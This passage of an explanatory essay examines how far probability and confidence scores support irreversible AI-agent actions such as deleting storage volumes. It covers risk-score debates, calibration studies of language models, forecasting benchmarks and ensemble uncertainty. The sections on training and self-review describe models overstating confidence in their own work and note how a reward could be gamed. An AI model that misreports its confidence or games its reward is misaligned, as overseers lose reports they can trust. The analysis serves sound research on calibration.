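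The models now agree closely enough, so the procedure stops. On the other 80 volumes they give 0.9 and 0.95, although all of those volumes are unused. Roth and colleagues say that the procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. If both models had started by giving 0.9 to all 100 volumes, the procedure would have changed nothing.

Roth and colleagues also consider an objection from someone they call Kasey. The models may agree to within one percentage point on 99% of people, but Kasey is in the remaining 1%. They reply that few people are in Kasey's position, so an institution can send those cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is better for the person. A company with an AI agent therefore has a sensible reason to stop and inspect a volume when two good models disagree about it. Agreement between the models is a weaker reason to go ahead, since both may make the same mistake.

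The procedure is also less helpful when the action threshold is close to 1, because two models' probabilities can agree to within one percentage point and still fall on opposite sides of a 99.9% threshold. The amount of data that guarantees success grows in proportion to 1/(α³ε²). With α and ε both at 0.1, that is about 100,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Telling 99.9% from 99.95% on all but 1% of volumes would require an α of 0.01 and an ε of about 0.0005, which raises the figure to about four trillion. The formula covers the worst case, and real data may require far less.

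### What outcomes can't show

No amount of data can answer some questions about individual probabilities. Roth and colleagues describe two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose half of all days at random before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. A record of dates and rainfall looks the same in both worlds.

Imrey and Dawid (2015) give a similar numerical example in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. In one large population, every offender has a 60% risk of committing another violent act. In another, 60% of offenders are certain to do so and 40% are certain not to. If a researcher draws two people at random from either population, the probability is 0.36 that both reoffend, 0.48 that exactly one does, and 0.16 that neither does. Larger samples don't distinguish the populations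 either, because the probabilities still match.

Repeated observations of the same people would help. With five observations of each of ten people, most people would have mixed results if everyone's risk were 60%, whereas each person's results would all be the same if their behaviour were fixed. Doctors can estimate one patient's risk of migraines or seizures this way. But Dawid warns that the risk may change between observations. A student who loses confidence after each failed exam may end up with a high failure rate largely because of bad luck in the first one.

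This kind of evidence is unavailable for an irreversible action, because nobody can delete the same volume five times to see how often it goes well. The company can only look for a visible feature that separates the certain volumes from the doubtful ones. If no such feature exists in any data it can obtain, its decision should be the same whether every volume has a 0.9 chance of going well or some have a chance of 1.0 and others 0.5.

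### The dispute over violence risk scores

Courts have argued over the same issue for years. Psychologists use scoring systems to estimate the risk that an offender will be violent again, and judges may rely on these estimates when deciding on parole or confinement. Researchers build the systems from data on groups, and Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, ask how precisely the systems can estimate an individual's risk. Earlier that year, the three had concluded that the margins of error for individuals were "so high as to render the test results virtually meaningless".

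One of the systems Hart and colleagues examined, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories. In the data they used, 41 of the 116 people in the fifth category (35%) were violent again. Hart and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for the group in the standard way and got 27% to 44%. They then put a sample size of 1 into the same formula and got 3% to 91% for an individual.

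Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, reply that this substitution makes no sense, since the 35% comes from a sample of 116 people. Imrey and Dawid add that a sample of one in which 35% reoffend would have to be a person who is partly violent and partly not. The formula also doesn't work for such small samples. Above all, an estimate of a group's rate is still an estimate of a group's rate when the sample size is changed.

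An example that Hart and colleagues used to support their method shows the problem. A player wins unless the dealer draws a diamond from a full deck, so the chance of winning is exactly 75%. Their method gives an interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. But the player knows the chance is 75% and is unsure only of which card will come up, which the 75% already expresses.

In a later study of 90 sex offenders, Hart and Cooke used a different method and again found wide margins for individuals. Imrey and Dawid show that these intervals describe groups of people with the same score and would narrow with more data. They call the rate for people who share certain characteristics an "individualized" risk, and distinguish it from a risk that belongs to one person alone. Standard statistical methods can't put an interval around one person's own risk without repeated outcomes from that person or further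 assumptions.

The critics are right about the margins, and Hart and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion from them. A probability states how uncertain we are about what one person will do, so that uncertainty is no reason to reject it. Imrey and Dawid point out that if someone had a 50% chance of attempting a murder next week, the authorities would at least consider acting, even though they couldn't predict whether the attempt would happen. Mossman and Sellke argue that if a court knows only an offender's category, unspecified differences between people in that category should not affect the decision. The sensible choice then depends on whether the estimated rate is above or below the threshold.

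That argument depends on the court knowing nothing else. Someone who learns that an offender can no longer walk should not keep using the 35%. Hart and colleagues were right that people in the same category may differ, and this is a good reason to look for further evidence when a decision is serious. Imrey and Dawid list other fair criticisms of risk scores. The samples may be too small, the scores may be out of date or build in discrimination, and two systems may put the same person in different categories. Whether a court may confine someone based on a probability alone is a separate question.

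### Probabilities as the output of a model

If we cannot find the true probability for one case, it may not exist. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a method that simplifies a situation and then turns the simplified description into a number. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because of the rate among women with the same gene mutation. Other doctors might have described her differently and obtained another number. Even the one-in-six chance of rolling any given number on a die depends on ignoring how someone throws it.

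On this view, probabilities are useful because they predict totals. Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated if they add up to the number of events that occur. A decision-maker can use such predictions to know how many events to expect, but not which ones. Höltgen proves that if predictions are calibrated within each set of outcomes with the same value to the decision-maker, the expected values add up to the total value the decision-maker actually receives.

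This condition matters when the stakes vary, which the earlier theorem didn't allow for. Suppose 10,000 volumes have a calibrated score of 0.999 for being unused, so ten of them are in use. Each correct deletion saves $100. Deleting a volume in use costs $90,000 if it is one of 100 important volumes and $10,000 otherwise. The score is above the action threshold for both kinds, and if the company applies it to every volume, it expects to gain $891,000 by deleting them all. But if all ten mistakes fall on important volumes, it gains only $99,000. In that case, the scores are calibrated for the 10,000 volumes together but not for the 100 important ones.

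Höltgen also explains why past calibration is evidence about the future. Suppose a model's predictions are too high by 0.2 on average across a large population. At most about 10% of samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. So a good record is unlikely to be due to chance, if the past cases are a fair sample of the population the new cases come from.

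This removes the question of which probability is the real one, so there is no need to look for a risk that belongs to Sam or to the volume alone. Someone still has to choose a reference class, by deciding whether to describe the volume as quiet, as the product of a test script or as the property of the disaster-recovery team. Höltgen's account gives a reason to prefer more informative predictions when they are calibrated, but the company may not have enough data to know whether they are.

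The account also gives least support where the stakes are highest. A company that makes thousands of deletions with similar costs can check whether its predictions match the outcomes in total. Höltgen shows that roughly equal stakes and rough calibration are enough, and that the predictions may come from different models, so the company can pool many kinds of decision. But if one deletion could cost far more than all the others combined, it has to be assessed alone. Its prediction of 0.999 will be close to the outcome, which is either 1 or 0, only if the volume turns out to be unused, and the company needed to know that before deleting it.

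## How far can the confidence scores of current AI models be trusted?

The agent's 99.9% confidence score for the storage volume could be a probability the model computed while writing its answer, a number it wrote when asked how sure it was, or the share of repeated attempts that led to the same answer. These methods can give very different scores for the same answer, so a user needs to know which one the developer chose and how well it has worked on similar tasks.

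### How a language model produces a score

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token and picks one. If the answer is a single token, that token's probability can serve as the confidence score. Suppose the agent must write A for "unused" or B for "in use", and the model gives A a probability of 0.72, B 0.08, and all other tokens together 0.20. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, divide the answer's probability by the total for all valid answers, which here gives A a score of 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. Without this step, the score would be 0.72. In their tests of small open models, this kind of choice changed the measured calibration error by 0.149 on average.

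Longer answers are harder to score. Multiplying the probabilities of ten tokens, each at 0.95, gives 0.60, so a long answer gets a low score even if it is certainly true. One remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities. Either way, the score measures how likely the model was to choose those particular words, and the probability is divided between phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "unused" and "not in use". Many companies also don't let users see their models' token probabilities.

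Users can ask any model to state its confidence as a number. The model generates this number like the rest of its text, so it need not match the token probabilities. On a hard test with ten options per question, Karmakar and Chatterjee found that five small models stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. The stated figures were also 25 to 60 points above the token-based scores for the same questions. On easier tests, neither method was consistently better calibrated.

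A third method is to show the model its finished answer and ask whether the answer is true. The score, called P(True), is either the probability the model gives to the token "True" or a number it outputs in reply.

A developer can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how many of the answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, refines this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Suppose the agent answers ten times who uses the storage volume, in ten different wordings. Six answers mean "nobody", three mean "the billing team" and one means "the backup service". In a simple version that counts answers, the entropy is

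−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and about 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. It would also be 2.30 if the developer compared wordings instead of meanings. To convert an entropy of 0.90 into a probability of being right, the developer has to find out how often past answers with similar entropy were right.

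*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these methods on 99 trivia questions. The table shows each method's AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

| Method | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
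| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Agreement did worst partly because a model can repeat the same mistake. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors, and two of Claude's eight, matched all three extra answers. There are too few errors for the exact figures to be reliable, but they show that unanimous agreement doesn't rule out a mistake.

Meyer and colleagues also kept each answer fixed and reworded the request for a score. This moved the scores of between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8, depending on the model and the wording. An engineer who requires a minimum score before a deletion should therefore also keep the wording of the score request constant.

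Stated confidence did much worse in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026), which tested ways to predict whether a coding agent's next piece of code would run without errors. On one set of tasks, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57, and its average token probability had an AUROC of 0.65. A statistical model designed by other researchers and trained on the pattern of the agent's token probabilities reached 0.82. The token probabilities therefore held more information about upcoming errors than the agent's stated confidence did.

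### Why training encourages overconfidence

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens the behaviour that earned it. Suppose a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so training reinforces guessing.

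This reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence. A model that guesses the result of a coin toss gets the same reward whether it states 50% or 99%, so training doesn't correct the exaggeration. Human raters may make it worse if they prefer answers that sound sure. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which training on human ratings distorted models' internal probabilities.

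One cure is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence. Mehul Damani and colleagues added a calibration reward to reinforcement learning in 2025. A simple reward of this kind gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence q and that outcome, which is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

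p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term disappears only when q equals p, so the model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. On the coin toss, stating 50% gives an average reward of 0.25, while stating 99% gives about 0.01. The remaining p² also rewards the model for finding better answers. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0%.

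This reward barely penalizes small errors near certainty. If the true chance is 99% and the model states 99.9%, its reward falls by only (0.009)², or 0.00008, on average. For the company with the storage volumes, each deletion loses an average of $901 if the chance is 99%, but only ten cents if it is 99.9%. A logarithmic penalty, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, would rise by about 0.014 on average for the same exaggeration. A developer who wants scores that support irreversible actions therefore has to choose the scoring rule with probabilities near 100% in mind.

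### When agents judge their own work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' confidence on work they often do. Three models each wrote a patch (a change to the code) for each of 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems with automatic tests. A second agent running on the same model then examined the patch and the surrounding code, without access to the test results, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

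| Model | Average stated chance | Patches that were right | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The last column shows what an engineer would score by ignoring the estimates and giving every patch the model's overall success rate. For all three models, this would score much better than using the estimates, which were far too high and hardly separated good patches from bad ones.

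Rescaling fixes only the first of these problems. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's scores using *Platt scaling*, which replaces each score s with 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), with a and b chosen to fit known outcomes. This cut GPT's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01.

Rescaling could not improve GPT's AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, because the formula preserves that order as long as a is positive. GPT's original scores had little connection with the outcomes, so the best-fitting curve is nearly flat. Scores of 90% and 60% might become 38% and 31%. The new scores are better calibrated, but the engineer still has no patch to accept unchecked and little idea which to check first. In a comparison by Grotov and Malykh, a constant guess had the lowest calibration error, 0.008.

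Kaddour and colleagues got some improvement by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs. In one task, a one-line patch was meant to make a book identifier appear in search results, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had given the patch an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

Across all the tasks, this instruction lowered the calibration error of GPT's scores to 0.30 and of Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. GPT's confidence fell by about the same amount on right and wrong patches, so rescaling the scores could have achieved the same improvement. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on wrong patches and 8 on right ones, which suggests that the reviewer was finding real faults. With only 100 tasks, however, a gap of this size could still be due to chance.

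Giving the models more information didn't reliably improve their confidence scores. All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before any code existed than after seeing the patch, though these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewing model more confident. While the work was in progress, confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by similar amounts in runs that went on to succeed and runs that didn't.

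Agreement between models wasn't much of a safeguard either. Before starting, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. An engineer who checked one model's prediction against the other two would usually have got the same wrong answer from all three.

### Scores that rank well but are far too high

A model's scores can be badly inflated and still be useful for choosing what to try first. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each a probability and then attempted them all over about three weeks. The researchers dropped 13 conjectures that were already solved or had faulty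 statements.

On the remaining 87 problems, the model's stated chance of success averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, a rate of 0.103. A computer checked the proofs, so nobody had to rely on the model's confidence in them.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

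The success rate rises with the model's confidence score, except for the single problem scored 0.90 or above, and the AUROC is 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a score of at least 0.75, or 24%, compared with 7% of the rest. A mathematician with limited time has good reason to start with those 17, although their success rate is far below what the scores indicate.

The model kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, so the study doesn't cover its lower scores, which may be more accurate. The request for 100 such problems may also have encouraged the model to inflate its scores to complete the list. Still, if the scores above 50% had been calibrated, about 60% of the problems would have had solutions, however the model chose them. The 87 cases also provide less evidence than 87 independent ones would, because some problems had closely related solutions. Three of the nine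 successes came from one linked group and two from another.

The storage agent selects its cases in a similar way. It proposes deleting only the volumes it classifies as unused, so its list includes any in-use volumes it has misclassified. A company should therefore measure the error rate on the proposed deletions, because the agent's accuracy across all volumes could be much higher than its accuracy on those.

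### Are newer models better?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted GAIA's 165 general research tasks and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline customers' requests. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models, and Claude models did especially well. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. This is the pattern to expect if developers mainly lowered the models' overall confidence. Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have deliberately worked on calibration, and suggest that the more structured tasks in τ-bench may make consistent behaviour easier.

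Confidence scores can also be a poor guide when an agent must choose between several answers to the same question. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) reports earlier findings that methods with good overall calibration are often poor at distinguishing right from wrong answers to a single question. A score can therefore identify which questions are hard without showing which of two proposed actions is safe.

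ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place at a particular time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25%.

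That comparison is harsher than it looks, because guessing at random and stating 25% confidence earns a good Brier score. A model that is right 69% of the time and always states 69% would score about 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five, had that accuracy and almost that score, so its confidence scores did about as well as a constant 69% would have. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, clearly failed. It scored 0.367, when always stating its own accuracy would have scored about 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 did well by the same standard, since always stating its own accuracy would have scored about 0.18.

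Confidence scores again show large errors on longer tasks. In September 2026, Sánchez gave six leading models 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents (*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*). When the models had to find the relevant documents among irrelevant ones, they stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers. The automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, and a provisional correction lowers the figure to about 50%.

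Users can't tell from either percentage how risky a confident answer is. If a perfectly calibrated model gave every answer a score of 90%, all its wrong answers would carry high confidence. Users need to know how often confident answers are wrong. With the original grading, GPT-5.6 gave 118 answers a score of 90 or more, averaging 98, and 19% of them were wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 81 such answers, averaging 94, and 11% were wrong. GPT-5.6 was clearly overconfident and Fable 5 only slightly so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and these figures may not hold for them.

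### Why forecasting looks different

AI systems do much better at estimating the chances of public events, such as elections and company results. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The team of professionals led the bot team by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

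The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, similarly reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

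Each of these events happens only once, like the deletion of a particular volume, so the results are evidence against the view that a model can't give a useful probability for a unique event. But forecasting is easier to get right than an agent's judgement of its own work, for several reasons.

Most of the best forecasters are systems built specifically for forecasting. The institute describes how the leading one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. By contrast, a coding agent usually gives its confidence as an afterthought, in a single reply.

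Forecasters also get regular feedback on their probabilities. Metaculus' *FutureEval* includes a main tournament every four months and a smaller one every two weeks, so developers can see which methods work and improve them. The company with the storage volumes may not learn for months that a deletion was wrong, and it learns nothing about the volumes it decided to keep unless someone inspects them.

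A forecasting model also isn't judging a plausible-looking patch it wrote itself, and someone else chooses its questions. It often has good public information as well. On some ForecastBench questions, the systems can see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous post, Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than that price, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. If this is right, part of the skill on these questions is staying close to a good estimate that was already available. A model judging whether one company's storage volume is in use has no market price to consult.

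Matching professionals is also a relative standard. An average score over many questions, most of them far from certain, is weak evidence of whether events given a 99.9% probability happen 999 times in 1,000. Alexander notes that researchers still have to learn how far the success carries over to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if some condition were met. "What would break if we deleted this volume?" is one such question.

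### What it would take to trust a score of 99.9%

These tests of leading models on their own answers were too small to confirm a score of 99.9%, even with perfect results. By the rule of three, confirming it would take about 3,000 independent outputs with that score and no errors. The largest test has 200 different questions, and a perfect record on those would show only that the error rate is below about 1.5%. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

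The way a question asks for confidence can rule out scores between 99% and 100%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the scores in the study by Khaitan and colleagues stopped at 0.99.

The answer key also has to be more reliable than the score it tests. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models' calibration looked better with the faulty tasks removed, because a wrong key makes a confident correct answer look like overconfidence. It is more dangerous for a grader to accept wrong answers. Sánchez checked 25 answers that the automatic grader had accepted and found them all correct, but notes that up to about 13% of accepted answers could still be wrong.

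Good overall calibration also doesn't show that a particular score is reliable enough to act on. Suppose 5% of an agent's outputs have a score of 99.9%, but only 97% of those are right. If every other score is perfectly calibrated, the expected calibration error is 0.05 × 0.029, or about 0.0015, which is very low. Yet the company would lose an average of about $2,900 on each deletion it made at that score.

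The scores would also have to separate right answers from wrong ones far better than they do now. In the test with irrelevant documents, Fable 5 gave 118 answers with a stated confidence, of which 95 were right and 23 wrong, so the odds of being right (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) were about 4 to 1. A 99.9% probability of being right means odds of 999 to 1. If a score is k times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, seeing that score multiplies the odds by k. To raise the odds to 999 to 1, a score would have to be about 240 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, but a score of 90 or more was only about twice as common.

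An agent can start from much better odds if its task is easier. If the company's records show that 99.9% of quiet volumes are unused, a score of 99.9% doesn't require the agent to tell used volumes from unused ones. The agent could give that score to every quiet volume without looking inside. The evidence for it would then come from the company's records, and the score would not help anyone find the one volume in 1,000 that is still in use.

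## What does a spread of estimates add to a single number?

A developer can collect several estimates of the same probability instead of relying on one score. Suppose ten versions of the storage agent each estimate the probability that a volume is unused. For a single deletion that has to happen now, deleting the volume is no safer when all ten estimates are 0.999 than when they range from 0.99 to 0.9999 with the same average. The spread matters when many deletions depend on the same estimate, or when somebody can learn more before acting.

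### Where the estimates come from

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Many parameter settings can fit the same training data but give different predictions for a new case. In Bayesian inference, a developer gives each setting a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability that the setting assigns to the training data, and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

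Suppose there are only two possible settings, with equal starting probabilities. Under one of them 90% of quiet volumes are unused, and under the other 60% are. The company inspects five quiet volumes and finds them all unused. The probability of this is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, if the share is 90%, and 0.6⁵, or 0.08, if it is 60%. After rescaling, the two settings have probabilities of 0.884 and 0.116. The prediction for the next quiet volume is an average weighted by these probabilities, 0.884 × 0.9 + 0.116 × 0.6, or about 0.865. In general, the averaged prediction is

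p̄(y | x) = Σ wₘ pₘ(y | x),

where x is the case, y is a possible answer, pₘ(y | x) is the probability that setting m gives to that answer, and wₘ is the probability of the setting.

A neural network has too many possible settings for anyone to do this exactly. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, review the usual approximations. Some fit a simple distribution around one good setting. A *deep ensemble* gives equal weight to several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, like the ten versions of the agent. *Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. During training, the developer switches off a random selection of its units at each step, a common way to prevent overfitting. The developer keeps doing this at prediction time and runs the same case many times, so each run uses a slightly different network.

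Few developers can afford to train ten versions of a large language model. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) instead uses a mathematical approximation, which it describes as the only practical method of its kind that the researchers know of for models that large. Asking one model the same question ten times can't replace training ten versions, because the parameters stay the same and only the random choice of tokens makes the answers differ.

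### Splitting the uncertainty in two

With several estimates, a developer can try to separate chance from ignorance. The usual method starts from the entropy H of a prediction, in bits. It is 1 for a prediction of 50% and 0 for a prediction that is certain. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + epistemic part.

The average of the separate entropies is the aleatoric part. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that if we assume a particular model is right, no doubt remains about which model to believe, so the entropy of its prediction can only reflect chance. The rest is the epistemic part, which comes from disagreement between the models. The table shows two pairs of models, each averaging 0.5.

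| Estimates | Average | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The confidence score is 50% whether two models estimate 0.9 and 0.1 or both estimate 0.5. With the spread, we can also tell that finding out which model is right would be useful in the first case but pointless in the second, where the models agree.

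Both parts are only estimates, though. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, warn that the epistemic part can be a very poor guide to how much uncertainty new data would remove. Suppose someone considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. The formula assigns 0.72 bits of uncertainty to chance and 0.28 to ignorance. Repeated tosses will remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads and none of it if the coin is fair. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total.

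Entropy may also be the wrong unit for someone making a decision. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty by the loss a decision-maker still expects after choosing the best available action. Suppose one storage volume has a 0.5 probability of being unused and another has 0.999. Their entropies are 1 bit and about 0.01 bits, so the 0.5 volume looks far more uncertain. At the usual stakes of $100 and $100,000, both probabilities are below the action threshold, so the company should leave both volumes alone, and it misses out on $100 for each one that was in fact unused. Compared with knowing the truth, its expected loss is $50 for the 0.5 volume and $99.90 for the 0.999 volume. These amounts are also the most it should pay for a perfect inspection of each, so inspection is worth more for the volume with almost no entropy.

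### For one decision, only the average counts

Suppose that model m has a probability wₘ of being the right one, and gives a probability pₘ that the volume is unused. With gain B and loss L, as in the threshold formula, the expected value of deleting is

Σ wₘ [pₘB − (1 − pₘ)L] = p̄B − (1 − p̄)L.

Only the average of the separate estimates remains on the right-hand side. In a 1987 paper, now online as *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), the philosopher Henry Kyburg gave a general version of this derivation that covers any choice among finitely many actions. He concluded that second-order probabilities contribute nothing conceptually to the analysis of uncertainty.

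In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl (2013) describes a coin made in a dishonest gambler's basement. There is an 80% chance that it is fair, a 10% chance that it lands heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lands heads 40% of the time. Most people feel less sure about this coin than about one from their own pocket. But if they have to bet on the next toss, they should bet as though it were fair.

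Being cautious about large losses doesn't change this. A single deletion has only two possible results, and p̄ fixes the probability of each, so value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk are the same whatever the spread. Only a rule based on the least favourable estimate instead of the average would treat the cases differently.

The company does need the separate estimates to calculate the average. In the earlier example, nine versions of the agent gave 0.9999 and one gave 0.991. A company that consulted only one of the nine would expect to gain about $90 from the deletion. The average of all ten is 0.99901, which lowers the expected gain to about 90 cents. Simeone warns that a developer runs this risk by replacing the distribution over parameters with the single best-fitting setting.

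The argument also assumes that the average is correct, given everything in the estimates. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, calls a model *epistemically calibrated* if, for every pattern of estimates, the share of positive outcomes among cases with that pattern equals the average estimate. Hoarau proves that in such a model the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the average.

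A company can check this against its records. Suppose 10,000 past deletions had an average estimate of 0.99, and 100 of them were wrong, as expected. If 64 of the errors were among the 1,000 deletions on which the versions disagreed most, the error rate was 6.4% for those deletions and 0.4% for the rest. The spread is then a useful warning sign, and the best way to use it is to correct the averages to 0.936 for the first group and 0.996 for the second, then apply the threshold rule to the corrected figures.

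Whether a method passes this kind of check depends on the task. In Hoarau's experiments, Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly epistemically calibrated on simple artificial data that suited its assumptions, but it was one of the worst methods on a collection of photographs.

### When the spread changes the decision

Suppose a company has two systems that delete storage volumes. The company knows for certain that System A errs in exactly 0.1% of cases. System B has a 1% chance of being faulty. If it is faulty, it errs in 10% of cases, and otherwise it never errs.

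| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error in one action | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average number of errors in 1,000 actions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one error in 1,000 actions | 63% | about 1% |
| Chance of more than ten errors in 1,000 actions | about 1 in 100 million | about 1% |
| Chance of an error in the next action after 50 clean trials | 0.1% | about 5 in a million |

Systems A and B have the same 0.1% risk of error on a single action. A's errors are independent, so over 1,000 actions the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. B's errors all depend on the same hidden fault. Over 1,000 actions, B has a 99% chance of making no errors and a 1% chance of making about 100.

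Which system is safer depends on what the company can survive. If a single error would ruin the company, it should choose B. If it could survive losing ten volumes but not 100, it should choose A, even though A will probably make a mistake. The same reasoning applies when many companies run copies of one agent, because a fault in the agent would affect them all at about the same time.

The spread also matters when the company can test the system first. If B is faulty, the probability of 50 clean trials is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. After 50 clean trials, the probability that B is faulty is therefore

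(0.01 × 0.9⁵⁰) / (0.01 × 0.9⁵⁰ + 0.99) ≈ 0.00005,

and a tenth of this, about five in a million, is the chance of an error in the next action. For A the trials change nothing, since nobody was in doubt about its error rate.

If the company lets either system delete 1,000 volumes unchecked, it loses $100 on average. If it first inspects 50 of the volumes that B selects for deletion, at $5 each, and stops using B if it finds an error, it gains about $98,000 on average. With A, the company learns nothing about the other 950 volumes by inspecting 50, so it has to inspect all 1,000 and gains $94,900 on average.

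B's rapid improvement depends on assuming that a sound B never errs. A company that couldn't assume this would have to use the rule of three, by which 50 trials without an error show only that the error rate is at most about 6%.

Pearl discusses a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter in which the same number can justify different actions. A patient arrives at a clinic where 10% of referred patients have stomach cancer. The doctor may not want to act on that 10% until the patient has answered many questions. If the estimate is still 10% afterwards, it may be reasonable to examine the stomach with a camera, because more questions are unlikely to change the estimate much.

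Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer any questions. Asking more won't change this estimate either, but the doctor is no surer of it than before. So a wide spread is a reason to wait only if someone can obtain the evidence that would narrow it. With this patient, the doctor has to act on the 10%.

### What an ensemble leaves out

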